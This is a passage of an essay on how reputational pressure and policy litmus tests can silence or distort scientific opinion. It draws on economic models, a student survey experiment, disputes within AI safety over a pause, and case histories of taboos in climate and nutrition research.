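Suppose she says that the method works, and it later proves to work. A loyalist would always have said so, while an unbiased adviser had only an 80% chance of getting that result. By Bayes' rule, the official's trust in her falls from 90% to 88%, even though she was honest and right. If the method fails, his trust falls to 64%. If she had said that it does not work, his trust would have risen to 100% in either case. Morris proves that whenever the advice carries any information, the suspect message lowers the adviser's reputation and the safe message raises it, whatever the truth turns out to be.

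An adviser who cares enough about future decisions will therefore give the safe answer whatever she finds. But the official can work this out, so he stops learning from the safe answer too. The loyalist also loses his reason to say that the method works, because nobody would believe him and saying it would hurt him more. The official ends up ignoring everyone, and his estimate stays at 50%. Morris notes the paradox that the harder honest advisers tried to distinguish themselves from biased ones, the more they sounded like them.

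He does not conclude that listeners should ignore what advice reveals about the adviser. Biased advisers moderate their claims when they have reputations to protect, and listeners sometimes find out who is biased. Either benefit sometimes outweighs the loss of the information that honest advisers hold back.

In the model in *Cancel Culture and Social Learning* (Marinovic, Cianciaruso and Guttman, 2022), speakers censor themselves only if a listener might gain directly from attacking dissenters. Morris's official, by contrast, gains nothing from thinking less of his adviser and would rather know the truth. In AI safety, an organisation that competes with a dissenter for donors might gain from an attack, but Morris's argument shows that silence could spread even if no one gained from attacking dissenters.

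The adviser's influence and her problem both depend on the official having to take her word. If she can publish her data and code, other people can check her result, and her reputation matters less. So the pressure to give the safe answer should be weakest for measurements that outsiders can repeat and strongest for judgements that nobody can check soon. Much of the argument over a pause depends on judgements of the second kind, such as whether China would keep to a treaty on AI or how likely a superintelligence is to escape control.

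### How silence distorts a head count

When people on one side of an issue stay silent more often than people on the other, a modest majority can look like a consensus or a small minority. In this invented example, 60 of 100 researchers favour a policy and 40 oppose it.

| Who speaks in public | Supporters heard | Opponents heard | Visible support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of supporters, 20% of opponents | 54 | 8 | 54 of 62, or 87% |
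| 20% of supporters, 90% of opponents | 12 | 36 | 12 of 48, or 25% |
| 50% of each | 30 | 20 | 30 of 50, or 60% |

The third row shows that silence does not distort the estimate if it is equally common on both sides. An observer who knew the speaking rates could correct the first two rows, for example by dividing 54 by 0.9 to recover the 60 supporters, but people seldom know those rates.

Preference falsification exaggerates support for a policy more than silence alone does. If half of the 32 quiet opponents in the first row claimed to support the policy, an observer would count 70 supporters among 78 speakers, or 90%. Newcomers who want to fit in would have even more reason to agree.

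### Braghieri's experiment on students

*Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission* (Braghieri, 2024) compares what American college students say in private and in public, and provides some direct evidence that political correctness destroys information. Economists had argued about political correctness for decades with little such evidence.

Braghieri ran the first round at the University of California, Santa Barbara, in late 2019 and planned for about 300 students, according to his 2021 draft. The students rated their agreement with 15 statements on a scale from 0 to 10. Ten were on sensitive subjects, such as reparations for slavery and the removal of Confederate statues, and five were on subjects students did not consider sensitive. An earlier survey had established which answers students thought were more acceptable on campus.

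Braghieri randomly assigned students to two groups. He promised one group complete anonymity and told the other that about 200 fellow students would see their individual answers. He also told the second group that they didn't need to give their names because the laboratory already had them. This was true, but he said it to make them doubt that their answers were confidential. He removed the names before sharing anything.

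On the sensitive statements, the public group's answers were 0.24 standard deviations closer to the acceptable end. That is about half a point on the scale, compared with a gap of about two points between liberal students and everyone else in private. Moderates and conservatives shifted much more than liberals did, so the political gap was one and a half times as large in private as in public, and the public answers made the campus look more uniform than it was.

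Braghieri shows mathematically that an audience could still recover people's real opinions despite this kind of shift if everybody exaggerated to the same degree, much as experienced readers discount the praise in letters of recommendation. But some people care more about their image than others. When a student publicly gives a statement 8 out of 10, she may be frank and mean 8, or nervous and mean 6, and the audience cannot tell which. People with different opinions may also all choose the same safe answer.

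To measure the loss, Braghieri checked how well the answers predicted other things about the students, including their politics, how much of a possible $100 prize they would share with a women's organisation, and whether they later signed an anonymous petition for compulsory training on sexual harassment. He used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The published version added students from a second campus in San Diego. Orlando's article about it for Braghieri's university, *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, reports that public answers were 30 to 50% less informative than private ones. This is the loss for a listener who understands the distortion perfectly.

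Real listeners lose more information, since Orlando reports that another group of students tended to take their peers' public answers at face value unless someone pointed out the pressure. In the first round, when the experimenters asked directly how private answers would differ, the students guessed the average shift fairly well, but most did not realise that it depended mainly on politics. More of them expected it to be largest among men and white students.

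The random assignment makes this good evidence that an audience changes what people say, but the size of the effect among AI researchers is uncertain. It could be larger, since the students risked only a little embarrassment in front of strangers and a researcher might risk a grant. But a researcher might also have built a career on arguing in public and have colleagues who value it, which could make the effect smaller. The statements were also more about values than facts, and people may find it easier to adjust an opinion about statues than a result that others can check.

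### How honest researchers can split for good

A field can divide even when nobody hides anything. In *Scientific Polarization* (2018), the philosophers Cailin O'Connor and James Weatherall built a model in which every agent honestly reports all of its results, and some agents still never reach the truth. The model was motivated partly by the long dispute among doctors over whether extended courses of antibiotics help patients with chronic Lyme disease.

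The agents choose between an old option, which they know succeeds half the time, and a new one, which might be slightly better or slightly worse. The new option is in fact better. An agent who thinks it is probably better uses it several times and shares the results, and everyone updates their beliefs. An agent who thinks it is probably worse sticks with the old option and so produces no evidence about the new one.

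If the agents trusted each other completely, they would apply Bayes' rule to every result. O'Connor and Weatherall instead assume that an agent is less sure of evidence from someone whose beliefs are far from its own. They use a version of Bayes' rule for uncertain evidence, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey devised:

P′(H) = P(H|E) × P′(E) + P(H|not E) × P′(not E).

H is the hypothesis that the new option is better, E is the reported evidence, P is a probability before hearing the report, and P′ is a probability afterwards. The agent's confidence that the evidence is real depends on distance:

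P′(E) = 1 − min(1, d × m) × (1 − P(E)).

Here d is the difference between the two agents' beliefs, and m is how quickly mistrust grows with that difference. Together, the two formulas mean that the listener moves only a fraction, 1 − d × m, of the way to the belief that Bayes' rule would give her. If d × m reaches 1, she does not move at all.

Ana and Ben, the two invented researchers who read the same study of monitors, illustrate this. Ana began by giving monitors a 20% chance of working and Ben gave them 80%. Accepting the favourable result raised Ana's estimate to 37% and Ben's to 90%. Now suppose Ben ran the study himself, and Ana's mistrust has a strength of 1.5. Their estimates start 0.6 apart, and 0.6 × 1.5 is 0.9, so she discounts the result by nine tenths and moves only a tenth as far as before, from 20% to 22%. Ben trusts his own work and still rises to 90%. The gap has grown from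 60 points to almost 69, and 0.69 × 1.5 is more than 1, so Ana will ignore Ben's next study and every later one, unless a run of bad results brings him back towards her. Since she expects monitors to fail, she works on something else and never finds out for herself whether they work.

If m is 1 or less, the disagreement cannot last. Two beliefs can never be a full 100 points apart, so Ana always moves a little and eventually changes her mind. If m is above 1, a permanent split is possible, and in O'Connor and Weatherall's simulations such splits became more common as mistrust grew.

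The model shows that a split can happen without dishonesty or stupidity, but not how often it does. It also leaves out remedies that real researchers have. In practice, Ana could ask for Ben's records, or run the trials herself to try to prove him wrong. A colleague whose belief falls between theirs could also repeat the study, and Ana would partly trust that colleague's results. A litmus test would remove some of those colleagues, since people in the middle are likely to give an answer that one side or the other dislikes.

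In a later paper, *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, Weatherall and O'Connor gave each agent beliefs on several unrelated topics and made agents trust each other less the more their beliefs differed overall. The agents formed factions whose members agreed on every topic. By analogy, if researchers decide whom to trust about monitoring by asking who supports a pause, their opinions about monitoring may come to line up with their opinions about a pause.

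This gives a researcher another, unselfish reason to hide a policy view. If her colleagues would stop believing her data once they knew she opposed a pause, she can keep their trust in the data by not mentioning her view. She faces the same choice as Morris's adviser, who gives up one honest message so that people will believe the rest.

### Private agreement with public statements

Most of the testimony from AI safety concerns people who were afraid to sign statements critical of AI companies. In November 2026 Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety led the MisAnthropic Statement, claimed that some groups, which he did not name, privately agreed with it but did not sign because they feared for their relationships or funding.

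Such groups could plausibly exist, since an organisation that tests Anthropic's models, for example, needs the company's cooperation. But Hendrycks was promoting the statement, and hidden supporters made his coalition look larger. His vagueness doesn't show whether he was exaggerating, because naming real groups would have exposed them to the penalty they feared. He could have let a journalist both sides trusted speak to the groups and report how many there were without naming them.

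People may also misstate their views when talking privately to an organiser. "I agree, but I can't sign" is a polite way to refuse, and people who doubt a statement may find it easier to blame their funders than to argue. Some of the private agreement that Hendrycks heard could therefore have been preference falsification, with people overstating their support for his position.

The same doubt applies to the employee who told Tegmark that he didn't sign the 2025 statement on superintelligence because he feared for his career, since Tegmark was gathering signatures. Boaz Barak assured colleagues at OpenAI that signing would not hurt them. He opposed the statement and had less reason to exaggerate the fear, though he had some reason to defend his employer. One commenter did not expect his assurance to lead to more signatures.

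The fear and the assurance can both be sincere, because Barak was judging by what had happened so far, while the employee was thinking about a whole career. A count of opinions based on the list misses the employee whether or not the fear is justified.

Fewer people have said that they hide their opposition to a pause from other safety researchers. This could mean that few do, or that those who do have no organiser to confide in. Nobody has run a campaign to collect the names of safety researchers who think a pause would be a mistake, so no organiser could report who was afraid to join.

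### Views that people had but did not write down

*Big Picture AI Safety*, which the research organisation FAR AI published in 2024, is the best source on private opinion in the field, but it is now mostly of historical interest. Between March 2023 and February 2024, an interviewer asked 17 experts what would happen with AI, what to do about it, and what mistakes the field had made. He asked them to answer from their own understanding and not defer to other people's opinions.

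He found more opposition to the field's standard views than he had expected, and thought the field was more split on important questions than an outsider might infer. Seven of the experts accepted, to some degree, the usual story of an AI with the wrong goals taking over, and two explicitly disagreed with it. When he asked about mistakes, common answers included too little independent thought, support for the leading AI companies, and advocacy of an unhelpful pause. He wrote that many ideas existed only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations at AI labs and shared offices.

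This may be because people in the field hide their disagreements, but it may also be because writing takes time and busy people don't write down most of what they think. Many of the experts also let him publish their names beside their opinions, which people who feared a penalty would be less likely to do. He chose them partly for diversity of opinion, so the spread of their answers cannot show how divided the field was. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an influential organisation that several experts criticised, was available for an interview.

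Other testimony suggests that the opposite opinion was once unwelcome. In *robo's Shortform*, a popular comment on LessWrong, robo (2024) wrote that between 2013 and 2023 people worried about AI tried to stop others from building dangerous AI by researching how to build AI, and that asking governments to make dangerous AI illegal was "considered gauche". If robo is right, support for a ban may have been more common in those years than it looked, as in the second row of the table. But this is one pseudonymous person's memory of a decade. Many people may have sincerely thought that governments would not listen, and changed their minds when the public turned out to be receptive.

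### Open dissent on the forums

People on LessWrong openly disagree with prevailing opinion and readers do not punish them for it, which suggests that fear has not silenced the field. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (November 2026), Katja Grace listed points on which she differed from the people she talked to. She thought that stopping dangerous AI soon mattered far more than avoiding too much regulation, and had the sense that the "sophisticated and worldly position" was to worry about over-regulation. She also thought that a society which stopped AI development would be unlikely to forget to restart it. She compared that worry to being on fire and not wanting anyone to put it out, in case one could never get warm again. Within a month the post had 398 points and 47 comments.

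Two months earlier, a post by Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, marked a year since the book of the same name, which argues for stopping, was published. The post received 526 points. On the other side, Barak had publicly explained why he would not sign the 2025 statement, and another commenter in the same discussion wrote that a relatively responsible developer should not stop on its own.

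Votes on LessWrong are anonymous, so they are closer than signatures to the private condition in Braghieri's experiment. Grace felt at odds with the people around her, and her post's 398 points could mean that many of them already agreed with her. But the readers who voted may not be the people she meets, and an upvote may mean only that a post was worth reading. The site also gives more weight to the votes of established users, so the score is not a count of voters.

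These posts are good evidence that someone can tell this community to stop AI, or refuse to join a campaign to stop it, and be listened to. But Grace and Yudkowsky have been well known in the field for years, and both lean towards stopping AI. The posts are weaker evidence about people with more to lose, such as a doctoral student who opposes a pause and needs a grant from someone who supports one. If she decided not to post her views, the forum's readers would not know.

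A survey could show how common her situation is, but no one appears to have asked AI safety researchers about a pause both anonymously and under their names. Braghieri's design would be easy to copy at a conference. The organisers could tell half the participants that their answers would appear next to their names, and promise the other half anonymity. They could also ask technical questions, such as how well monitoring works, to see whether the pressure affects what people say about findings as well as policy.

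Until someone runs such a survey, the most useful clue is the difference between what people say on forums and what they sign. A nervous employee can argue for or against a pause under a pseudonym on LessWrong, as robo did, but needs to use her real name to sign an open letter, apply for a grant or speak at a conference. A field with open debate on its forums could therefore still have many people who hide their views when their names are attached.

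## What did policy tests do to climate research?

Climate research has a longer record of views that people found awkward to voice than AI safety does. Climate researchers have openly described two subjects as taboo: adapting to climate change, and cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. Many people feared that studying either would weaken the case for cutting emissions, so a scientist could accept everything in the official reports on global warming and still seem disloyal.

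### Adaptation as surrender

Adaptation means preparing for a changed climate, for example by building sea walls or planting different crops. It was once a respectable idea. In 1983 the US Environmental Protection Agency thought deep emission cuts were unfeasible, so it called adaptation the best way forward, according to the political scientist Ina Möller in *Different Takes* (2026), an essay collection on SRM360, a website about reflecting sunlight. By 1992 Al Gore, soon to be vice-president, was calling adaptation a "kind of laziness".

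*Climate change 2007: Lifting the taboo on adaptation* (Pielke, Prins and colleagues, 2007), a commentary in *Nature*, quoted a comparison between the taboo on adapting to climate change and the religious right's distaste for sex education. Advocates of emission cuts feared that people who expected to cope with warming would do less to prevent it, just as opponents of sex education fear that teaching teenagers to avoid the consequences of sex will encourage them to have it.

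They had some reason to worry. Oreskes and colleagues (2010), in *Adaptation to Global Warming*, noted that a spokesman for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had stressed people's capacity to adapt. Oreskes and colleagues answered that climate models could not yet predict what a particular region would have to adapt to, so nobody could say that adapting would be cheaper than cutting emissions. They wanted governments to adapt and cut emissions.

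Pielke and colleagues also wanted both, but thought climate policy was biased against adaptation. The UN climate treaty counted a measure as adaptation only if it responded to changes caused by greenhouse gases. Under the treaty's Kyoto Protocol, rich countries' voluntary payments covered only the extra costs those changes imposed on poor countries, so a flood defence that a city needed anyway did not qualify.

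This definition drew attention away from larger dangers. In the Philippines, officials had begun to plan for a sea-level rise of 1 to 3 millimetres a year, while groundwater pumping was lowering the land by several centimetres a year or more. According to one estimate that Pielke and colleagues cited, the number of people at risk from malaria would double by 2080 without climate change, and climate change would add at most 7%.

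The taboo probably affected research too, but the evidence is indirect. The IPCC (2007), the UN body that reviews climate science, found that research on how much adaptation could achieve was less developed than research on cutting emissions. It also said that what adaptation can achieve often depends on the place, which makes it harder to study in general terms even without a taboo.

Funding is harder still to compare because the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that tracks foreign aid, began to label aid for adaptation only with spending in 2010, after the taboo had weakened. The change in official attitudes is clearer. Pielke reported in *Al Gore Comes Around on Adaptation* that Gore told The Economist he had changed his mind because poor countries needed help. The Paris Agreement of 2015 set a global goal for adaptation, and the Green Climate Fund, which finances projects in developing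 countries, aims to split its money evenly between adaptation and emission cuts.

Attitudes changed partly because past emissions had made some warming unavoidable, and because developing countries were asking for help with floods and storms that would come whatever happened to emissions.

Pielke used the term "nonskeptical heretics" in *LA Times on Adaptation* (Pielke, 2008) for people like himself, who accepted the IPCC's science but disputed common assumptions about policy. Such people would fail a political litmus test despite passing a scientific one. However, Pielke was a party to the dispute, and his account does not show how many of them lost grants or jobs.

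### Paul Crutzen breaks a second taboo

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting a little more sunlight back into space, but it would leave the carbon dioxide in the air. In the best-known version, aircraft or balloons would put sulphur particles in the stratosphere, as large volcanic eruptions do. Critics often call the temptation to rely on such a remedy a "moral hazard", by analogy with insured drivers who take less care. *Green Moral Hazards* (Wagner and Zizzamia, 2021) suggests that the term may be a misnomer.

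The chemist Paul Crutzen, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work on the ozone layer, began *Albedo Enhancement by Stratospheric Sulfur Injections* (2006) with a dilemma about air pollution. He wrote that particle pollution kills more than 500,000 people a year, but that cleaning the air would speed up warming because sulphur particles reflect sunlight.

He used the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo to estimate how much sulphur would offset the warming from cleaner air. Six million tonnes in the stratosphere had reduced the heating of the planet by 4.5 watts per square metre, or 0.75 watts for each million tonnes. Cleaning the air would add about 1.4 watts, so offsetting it would take about 1.9 million tonnes. The particles fall out within one to two years, so maintaining that amount would require adding one to two million tonnes a year, at a cost of $25–50 billion.

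Crutzen wrote that such research "should not be tabooed". He proposed starting with computer models and moving to small tests in the atmosphere if the results were good. He warned that the idea must not become an excuse for inadequate climate policies, and that the method might damage the ozone layer.

The journal printed six critical commentaries alongside Crutzen's essay. According to RealClimate (2006), a blog by climate scientists, people generally saw geoengineering as "fringe entertainment at best". In BioEd Online's *Should we flood air with sulphur*, the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt warned that people who didn't want to do anything about greenhouse gases would seize on the idea. Crutzen agreed that cutting emissions would be best, so he and Schmidt differed mainly over whether the research was worth the political risk.

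Research then grew quickly. Ben Kravitz, who entered the field in 2007, told SRM360 that it had taken him a couple of days to read every paper published on geoengineering. Ten years later, *Was breaking the taboo on research on climate engineering* (Lawrence and Crutzen, 2017) described a proliferation of studies and several large national and international projects.

Crutzen may get too much of the credit. Möller points out that an official American report had discussed geoengineering in 1992, and that American and British institutions held workshops on it in 2003 and 2004. Two researchers at Lawrence Livermore, an American government laboratory, also published a computer simulation of it in 2000, despite what one of them, Govindasamy Bala, remembers as a taboo on talking about the subject.

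Declan Fahy, who studies scientists as public figures, thinks the essay was influential mainly because Crutzen wrote it. This fits Kuran's account of why people stay silent. Crutzen, a 72-year-old Nobel laureate, had little to lose by speaking first, and younger researchers could then cite him.

### The Harvard balloon and the campaign for a ban

In an experiment called SCoPEx, the Harvard scientists David Keith and Frank Keutsch planned to release a small plume of particles from a balloon in the stratosphere and measure how it behaved. The first flight, over Kiruna in northern Sweden, would have tested the equipment without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, joined Swedish environmental groups in opposing the flight. Their *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights* said the flight would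 help to develop a technology that carried "risks of catastrophic consequences". *Dimming the midnight sun* (2023), a study of the council's opposition, reports that the council also objected because nobody had consulted the Sámi.

The flight never took place. In March 2024 Shaw and Stock, in *An Update on SCoPEx*, announced on Harvard's behalf that Keutsch was no longer pursuing the experiment, but gave no reason. Scientific American's *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down* attributed the failure to opposition from environmentalists and Indigenous residents, and ETC Group's *Another defeat for solar geoengineering* (2024) celebrated it as a victory for the experiment's opponents. Harvard continued its other research on solar geoengineering.

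This was not a clear litmus test, because the opponents objected to a project and to what it might lead to, and a community has a reasonable claim to be asked about experiments above its land. Ten members of a research team led by Sikina Jinnah, some of whom sat on the experiment's advisory committee, argued in *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?* (Jinnah, Talati and colleagues, 2024) that standard rules, agreed before anyone proposes a flight, could reduce such tensions.

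Other opponents want to stop the whole line of work. In January 2022 more than 60 senior scholars launched the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, a campaign that more than 640 now support. Their open letter, *We Call for an International Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering*, gives three reasons:

- nobody can fully know the risks, which would differ between regions and could affect food and water;
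- hope of a future remedy would give lobbyists and governments an argument for delaying emission cuts;
- no international body could control the technology fairly, and a few powerful countries might use it against the wishes of most others.

The campaigners want governments to refuse public money and patents for solar geoengineering, ban outdoor experiments, and never deploy it. They say this would not restrict legitimate climate research. But they also want governments to oppose treating the technology as a policy option in international bodies, including in IPCC assessments. That demand could keep evidence from policymakers, even evidence that the technology is dangerous.

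*Why research on geoengineering*, from the European research project IMPLICC, accepts that the subject could distract from cutting emissions and agrees that cuts should come first. But it argues that the world might one day need to buy time during a climate catastrophe. Frank Biermann, who leads the non-use campaign, rejects this argument. In Utrecht University's *Global coalition of leading scientists calls for International Non-Use Agreement*, he says that research will not prepare a Plan B and will "simply delay and derail" climate policy.

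Biermann's prediction is hard to test because nobody knows how emissions would have changed if the taboo had lasted. SRM360 reports that carbon dioxide emissions reached a record in 2025, more than 25% above their level when Crutzen wrote, but they were already rising when few people studied geoengineering. The objection about international control does not depend on this prediction, and more laboratory research would not answer it.

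By 2025, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency had announced a programme that included small outdoor experiments, while Florida had banned geoengineering. *Invitation to co-sign an open letter supporting applied-science testing and piloting* (2026), by Ron Baiman and Michael MacCracken, sought signatures for a letter in favour of field tests. The goal was 42, to match the number of names on a critical paper that Martin Siegert and others had published in 2025. Equal numbers would show that both views had supporters, but not which view was right.

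### Pressure to sound less alarming

Other pressures pushed climate scientists to play down the danger. In *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) used several earlier reviews to compare the IPCC's projections with what happened later. In 2001 the IPCC had projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. Brysse and colleagues concluded that scientists tend to demand stronger evidence for alarming conclusions than for reassuring ones, which they called "erring on the side of least drama".

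A false alarm in 1992 shows how scientists can learn this caution. NASA researchers found high levels of an ozone-destroying chemical over the Arctic and warned that a hole in the ozone layer could open that spring. The chemistry was sound, but the late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. The Washington Times accused NASA of crying wolf for ideological reasons. An agency spokesman said it would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". An Arctic hole did form in 2011, after a long cold spell.

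The IPCC's 2007 report projected a sea-level rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100, a cautious estimate that left out any future acceleration in ice-sheet changes. Parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet were already changing faster than the models had simulated, but the authors had no reliable way to forecast what would come next. Soon afterwards, some scientists published estimates as high as two metres. Several IPCC authors told researchers that they had made the best judgement possible with the evidence they had, which is a fair defence.

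The broader evidence for a bias is suggestive. Brysse and colleagues relied on a few reviews with overlapping data. The IPCC's first report had projected too much warming and sea-level rise, and its later temperature projections were about right. But Brysse and colleagues also interviewed scientists, including Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole. He thought that scientists' best guesses about the climate were often more severe than the figures in the IPCC's reports.

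Politics was only part of their explanation. They found the same reluctance in the debate over whether a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs, where no industry had anything to lose. Scientists value restraint, so a dramatic claim can damage their reputation among colleagues as well as with the public.

Some of the outside pressure was organised. *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, documents how a small group of scientists, some with ties to tobacco or fossil fuel companies, disputed the evidence on smoking, acid rain, the ozone layer and global warming. Their campaigns made well-supported findings look uncertain, which helped delay regulation. One target was Ben Santer, the lead author of the chapter in the IPCC's 1995 report that attributed warming to human activity. The ozone chemist Neil Harris told Brysse and colleagues that industry had "absolutely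 vilified" Santer and that other scientists became more cautious as a result.

Manufactured doubt also made honest criticism harder to recognise. A scientist who says that coastal building adds more to hurricane losses than warming does may be right, but a lobbyist can use the same claim to argue against emission cuts. Listeners who know this have a reason to distrust the scientist, just as the official in Morris's model has a reason to distrust an adviser whose honest advice sounds like a company's.

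Brysse and colleagues knew of no comparable case in which environmentalists had attacked scientists for not being dramatic enough about ozone. Conservatives and industry made it risky to say that the danger was large. The taboos suggest that environmentalists instead made it risky to discuss some of the responses.

### Patrick Brown's wildfire paper

The climate scientist Patrick Brown claimed in 2023 that adaptation was still an unwelcome subject. On 30 August, he and seven co-authors reported in Nature that warming had made extreme daily wildfire growth in California 25% more frequent on average. Six days later, he wrote *I Left Out the Full Truth to Get My Climate Change Paper Published* for The Free Press, an American news site.

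Brown said he had studied only the effect of warming because he knew that journal editors wanted a simple story about climate change. He said that forest management and fires started by people could matter as much or more, but that including them would have made publication less likely. He also said that successful authors play down practical remedies and choose measures that produce large numbers. He was a new assistant professor when he began the work, and prestigious journals had rejected his earlier papers that did not follow this formula.

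Magdalena Skipper, Nature's editor-in-chief, replied that the journal had no preferred narrative and accused Brown of poor research practices. She pointed out that the omission had come up in peer review and that the authors had argued against including other factors (Carbon Brief, *Factcheck*, 2023). She also named recent Nature papers that did not fit his account, including one that attributed the Amazon's reduced carbon absorption to weaker law enforcement rather than climate change.

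In the reviewers' comments, which Nature had published, one reviewer listed vegetation, the causes of ignition and fire management among the factors the study did not directly account for. The authors answered that including everything would be very difficult and that the effect of warming alone was a "much cleaner but more narrow question". Brown later said that a reviewer had asked only about humidity and that he had raised the non-climate factors himself, but the published comments contradict this.

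His claim that the paper was honest had stronger support. In the Breakthrough Institute's *Correcting the Record Regarding My Essay in The Free Press*, he explained that the paper openly held the other factors constant. Some of his critics, including at least one co-author, agreed that it was clear about what it excluded, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A climate scientist wanted to start a debate in academia* (2023). Another co-author, Steven Davis, told Carbon Brief that nobody knew whether a different paper would have been rejected.

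The reviews are good evidence against Brown's account of this paper, but they cannot show whether Nature's editors generally prefer papers about warming. Published counterexamples would not settle the question either, since Brown claimed only that other papers were harder to publish. To find out, someone would have to send editors equally good manuscripts that reached different conclusions, as Clark and colleagues proposed for other subjects. Even if Brown was wrong about the editors, his belief that they had this preference still led him to choose a study he considered less useful.

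### Does advocacy cost a scientist credibility?

Scientists may also hide policy views for fear of losing the public's trust. In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested this fear on a nationally representative sample of 1,235 American adults. Participants read a biography of an invented climate scientist, Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts, as a member of the team explained in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?*

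The researchers randomly varied the post across what Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests* describes as six levels of advocacy, from simply giving information to backing a specific policy. Participants then rated Wilson's credibility. He lost none by discussing policy options, urging people to act, or recommending limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* reports that he lost credibility only when he supported building new nuclear power plants, which many environmental groups opposed.

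Random assignment makes this good evidence that readers reacted to the particular policy and not to advocacy in general. The experiment does not show why nuclear power was different, because Wilson endorsed only two specific policies. The climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the findings but warned scientists, in *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), not to take them as permission to say anything they liked.

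The experiment measured how strangers judged one post, not how colleagues judge a grant application. The nonskeptical heretics were worried about their colleagues' judgment, and a scientist could lose standing in the field while keeping the public's trust.

### What carries over to AI safety

Some supporters of an AI pause worry that good results from technical safety research could weaken the case for stopping, much as Gore worried about adaptation. But emissions kept rising while adaptation was out of favour, and people needed the research anyway. That is a reason not to neglect technical safety research in case a pause doesn't happen. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has compared AI safety with environmentalism more generally.

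But the comparison is unfair to supporters of a pause in two ways. A sea wall that is slightly too low still prevents some floods, whereas people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone think that a slightly inadequate safety method would save nobody. And research on sea walls does not raise emissions, while some safety research helps companies sell AI models by making them more useful. These differences are stronger reasons to ask what a particular project would do than to distrust everyone who works on safety without supporting a pause, especially since research on monitoring is one way to learn how much a failure would matter.

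Industry also plays a different role in AI than in climate. Fossil fuel companies paid to spread doubt that their products were dangerous, but the heads of several AI companies have warned about the dangers of theirs, and those companies employ many safety researchers. Suspicion of industry therefore extends to people who warn of danger as well as those who offer reassurance, so it is a poor guide to who is right.

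In 1992, NASA's scientists made a specific prediction about ozone loss, and critics treated its failure as proof of bad faith. AI researchers who expect the same treatment have a reason to make vaguer predictions or none. Climate scientists could at least check their projections against measurements of sea level and temperature, as Brysse and colleagues did when they looked for bias. AI researchers can check forecasts of what models will be able to do next year, but not estimates of the chance of extinction.

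They may also have less time to correct a mistake. The taboo on adaptation lasted about fifteen years, and researchers could still do useful work when it ended because the climate changes over decades. Only three and a half years passed between the first pause letter and the AI executives' calls for a slowdown. If a litmus test kept people from studying a safety method for even that long, companies could build the models that required it before anyone resumed the research.

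## What did policy tests do to nutrition research?

Most of the evidence about taboos in climate research comes from people's recollections. Nutrition research has better measurements, because several teams have measured how scientists describe and cite results on subjects where health campaigners want a particular answer. It has also had two long disputes, over body weight and red meat, in which both sides left a public record.

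### White hat bias

Cope and Allison (2010), in *White hat bias*, used the title phrase to mean distorting evidence, deliberately or not, to help a cause that seems good. They suspected that zeal and anger at the food industry encouraged it. Kumanyika (2005), an obesity researcher who also did policy work, had described the same danger in *Obesity, Health Disparities, and Prevention Paradigms*. She worried that public health's commitment to advocacy could turn a scientist into a "believer" who finds it hard to consider new information objectively.

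Cope and Allison looked at how later papers described two trials of sugary drinks. In the first, published in 2004, English schoolchildren had lessons that discouraged fizzy drinks. A year later, fewer of them were overweight than in classes without the lessons, but their average body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) had hardly changed relative to those classes. In the second, published in 2006, researchers delivered sugar-free drinks to teenagers' homes. They found no significant effect on BMI overall, but found one among the heaviest third. Anyone summarizing either trial honestly would have to call its results mixed.

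Most summaries of the two trials exaggerated the evidence against sugary drinks. FoodNavigator's *Study claims obesity research is distorted* (2009) reported that Cope and Allison reviewed 165 papers that cited the first trial and 41 that cited the second. Lusk's *Do Scientists Mislead?* quotes their finding that 84.3% of papers exaggerated the first trial's evidence and 66.7% exaggerated the second's. Only four papers, or 3.5%, understated the first trial's evidence, and none understated the second's. Four is 3.5% of about 114, so the first trial's percentages must leave out some fifty of the 165 papers, perhaps because they cited the trial without describing its results.

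The evidence on breastfeeding was less systematic. According to SupplySide Supplement Journal's *White-Hat Bias Skews Obesity Research*, Cope and Allison found several examples of authors who selectively included data to support the theory that breastfeeding prevents obesity. They also found that studies of both subjects were more likely to be published if their results were statistically significant.

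The errors about sugary drinks clearly ran in one direction, but righteous zeal may not explain them. Trinquart, Johns and Galea (2016), in *Why do we think we know what we know?*, point to earlier studies showing that medical authors prefer to cite positive, significant findings in general. Separating the two explanations would require checking whether later papers also exaggerated a trial's positive result when it was unwelcome to campaigners.

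Both authors had taken money from food and drink companies, and Cope had recently accepted a job with a company that made soy ingredients. Allison told FoodNavigator that none of his industry contacts had prompted the research. The American Beverage Association publicised the research in *Top obesity researcher charges bias in beverage and breastfeeding articles*. These are reasons to check how the pair classified the papers, which are public.

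Financial ties to industry have their own measurable effect on conclusions. Bes-Rastrollo, Schulze and colleagues (2013), in *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Reporting Bias*, compared systematic reviews of whether sugary drinks cause weight gain. Ten of the twelve conclusions by authors without food industry ties were that they do, while five of the six by authors with such ties were that the evidence was insufficient. A 2018 review, *Source of bias in sugar-sweetened beverage research*, set out to compare white hat bias with industry funding. *The Commercial Determinants of Health and Evidence Synthesis (CODES)*, a guide for people who write systematic reviews, reports the 2018 review's central result: the odds of a weak or null conclusion about harm were 57 times as high in industry-related studies as in independent ones. The guide concludes that worries about white hat bias are considerably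 overstated.

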